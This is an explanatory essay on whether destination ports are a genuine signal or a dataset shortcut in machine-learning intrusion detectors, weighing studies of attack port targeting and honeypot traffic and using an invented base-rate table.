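Even if every test showed that a model relied on the destination port, researchers could still disagree about whether the port was a shortcut. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) argues for keeping the port in an intrusion detector trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 because many attacks target particular services. It points out that password-guessing attacks concentrate on ports 22, 3389 and 445, which computers use for remote access and file sharing, while web attacks concentrate on 80 and 443. The port had an importance score of about 0.18, behind packet length at 0.24.

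*A Study on Transferability of Deep Learning Models for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023) examined detectors trained on one type of attack and tested on another. For the attack pairs it analysed, the destination port was the only feature that automatic feature selection chose every time. This suggests that the port can help beyond a single type of attack.

Measurements of real traffic also show that attackers prefer certain ports. *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026), from the Japanese security organisation JPCERT/CC, reports that port 23 was the most frequently contacted port on most of the organisation's sensors around the world. Port 23 is used by Telnet, an old, unencrypted protocol for controlling a machine remotely.

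The opposing argument is that datasets greatly exaggerate the link. D'hooge and colleagues concede that the argument about targeted services has "some merit", but object that the simulated users in these datasets contact only a few services. Cao and colleagues left ports out of their detector partly because they wanted it to work on different networks. The high importance score on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 doesn't refute these objections, because it comes from a dataset where the port alone gives 89.7% accuracy. The transfer results don't refute them either if the different attacks were tested against the same narrow range of benign traffic.

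How strongly a port indicates an attack depends on benign traffic as much as on attacks. In each network in this invented example, one flow in 100 is an attack, and half of the attacks go to port 22. The networks differ only in how often ordinary users contact that port.

| | Recorded test network | Company with many administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that go to port 22 | 50% | 50% |
| Benign flows that go to port 22 | 0.1% | 5% |
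| Flows to port 22 that are attacks | 83% | 9% |

The attackers behave identically in both columns. A detector that learned the first relationship would raise mostly false alarms at the company, even though attackers do target port 22. If nobody at another company used port 22, almost any connection to it would be worth investigating.

The port alone does not show whether traffic is malicious, even on decoy machines, which have no ordinary users. In *Cloud Watching*, Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023) studied such decoys at five cloud providers and two educational institutions. They counted traffic as malicious if it tried to log in, bypass a login or change the state of the service. By this definition, 34% of the traffic to the Telnet port and 24% of the traffic to port 22 was not malicious. On port 80, 75% of the payloads contained no exploit. Some of this traffic may have been reconnaissance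 for a later attack, which the definition does not count as malicious.

The port doesn't always identify the service either. Izhikevich and colleagues found that at least 15% of the scanners contacting ports 80 and 8080 were not using the web protocol those ports normally carry. Attackers also change which ports they target. NICT, a Japanese research institute that monitors unused internet addresses, found that the share of packets sent to port 23 fell from 17.9% in 2024 to 14.4% in 2025, while attacks on a wider variety of ports increased.

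Deleting the port removes useful information if the port does indicate the attacked service. Without ports, application fields and host identifiers, Roy and Minu's detectors no longer found any DNS beacons, though it is unclear which of these removals mattered. A designer who wants to keep the port could record ordinary traffic on the network where the detector will run and combine it with attacks on the services that network offers. Comparing detectors with and without the port on that combined traffic would show whether the port helps there.
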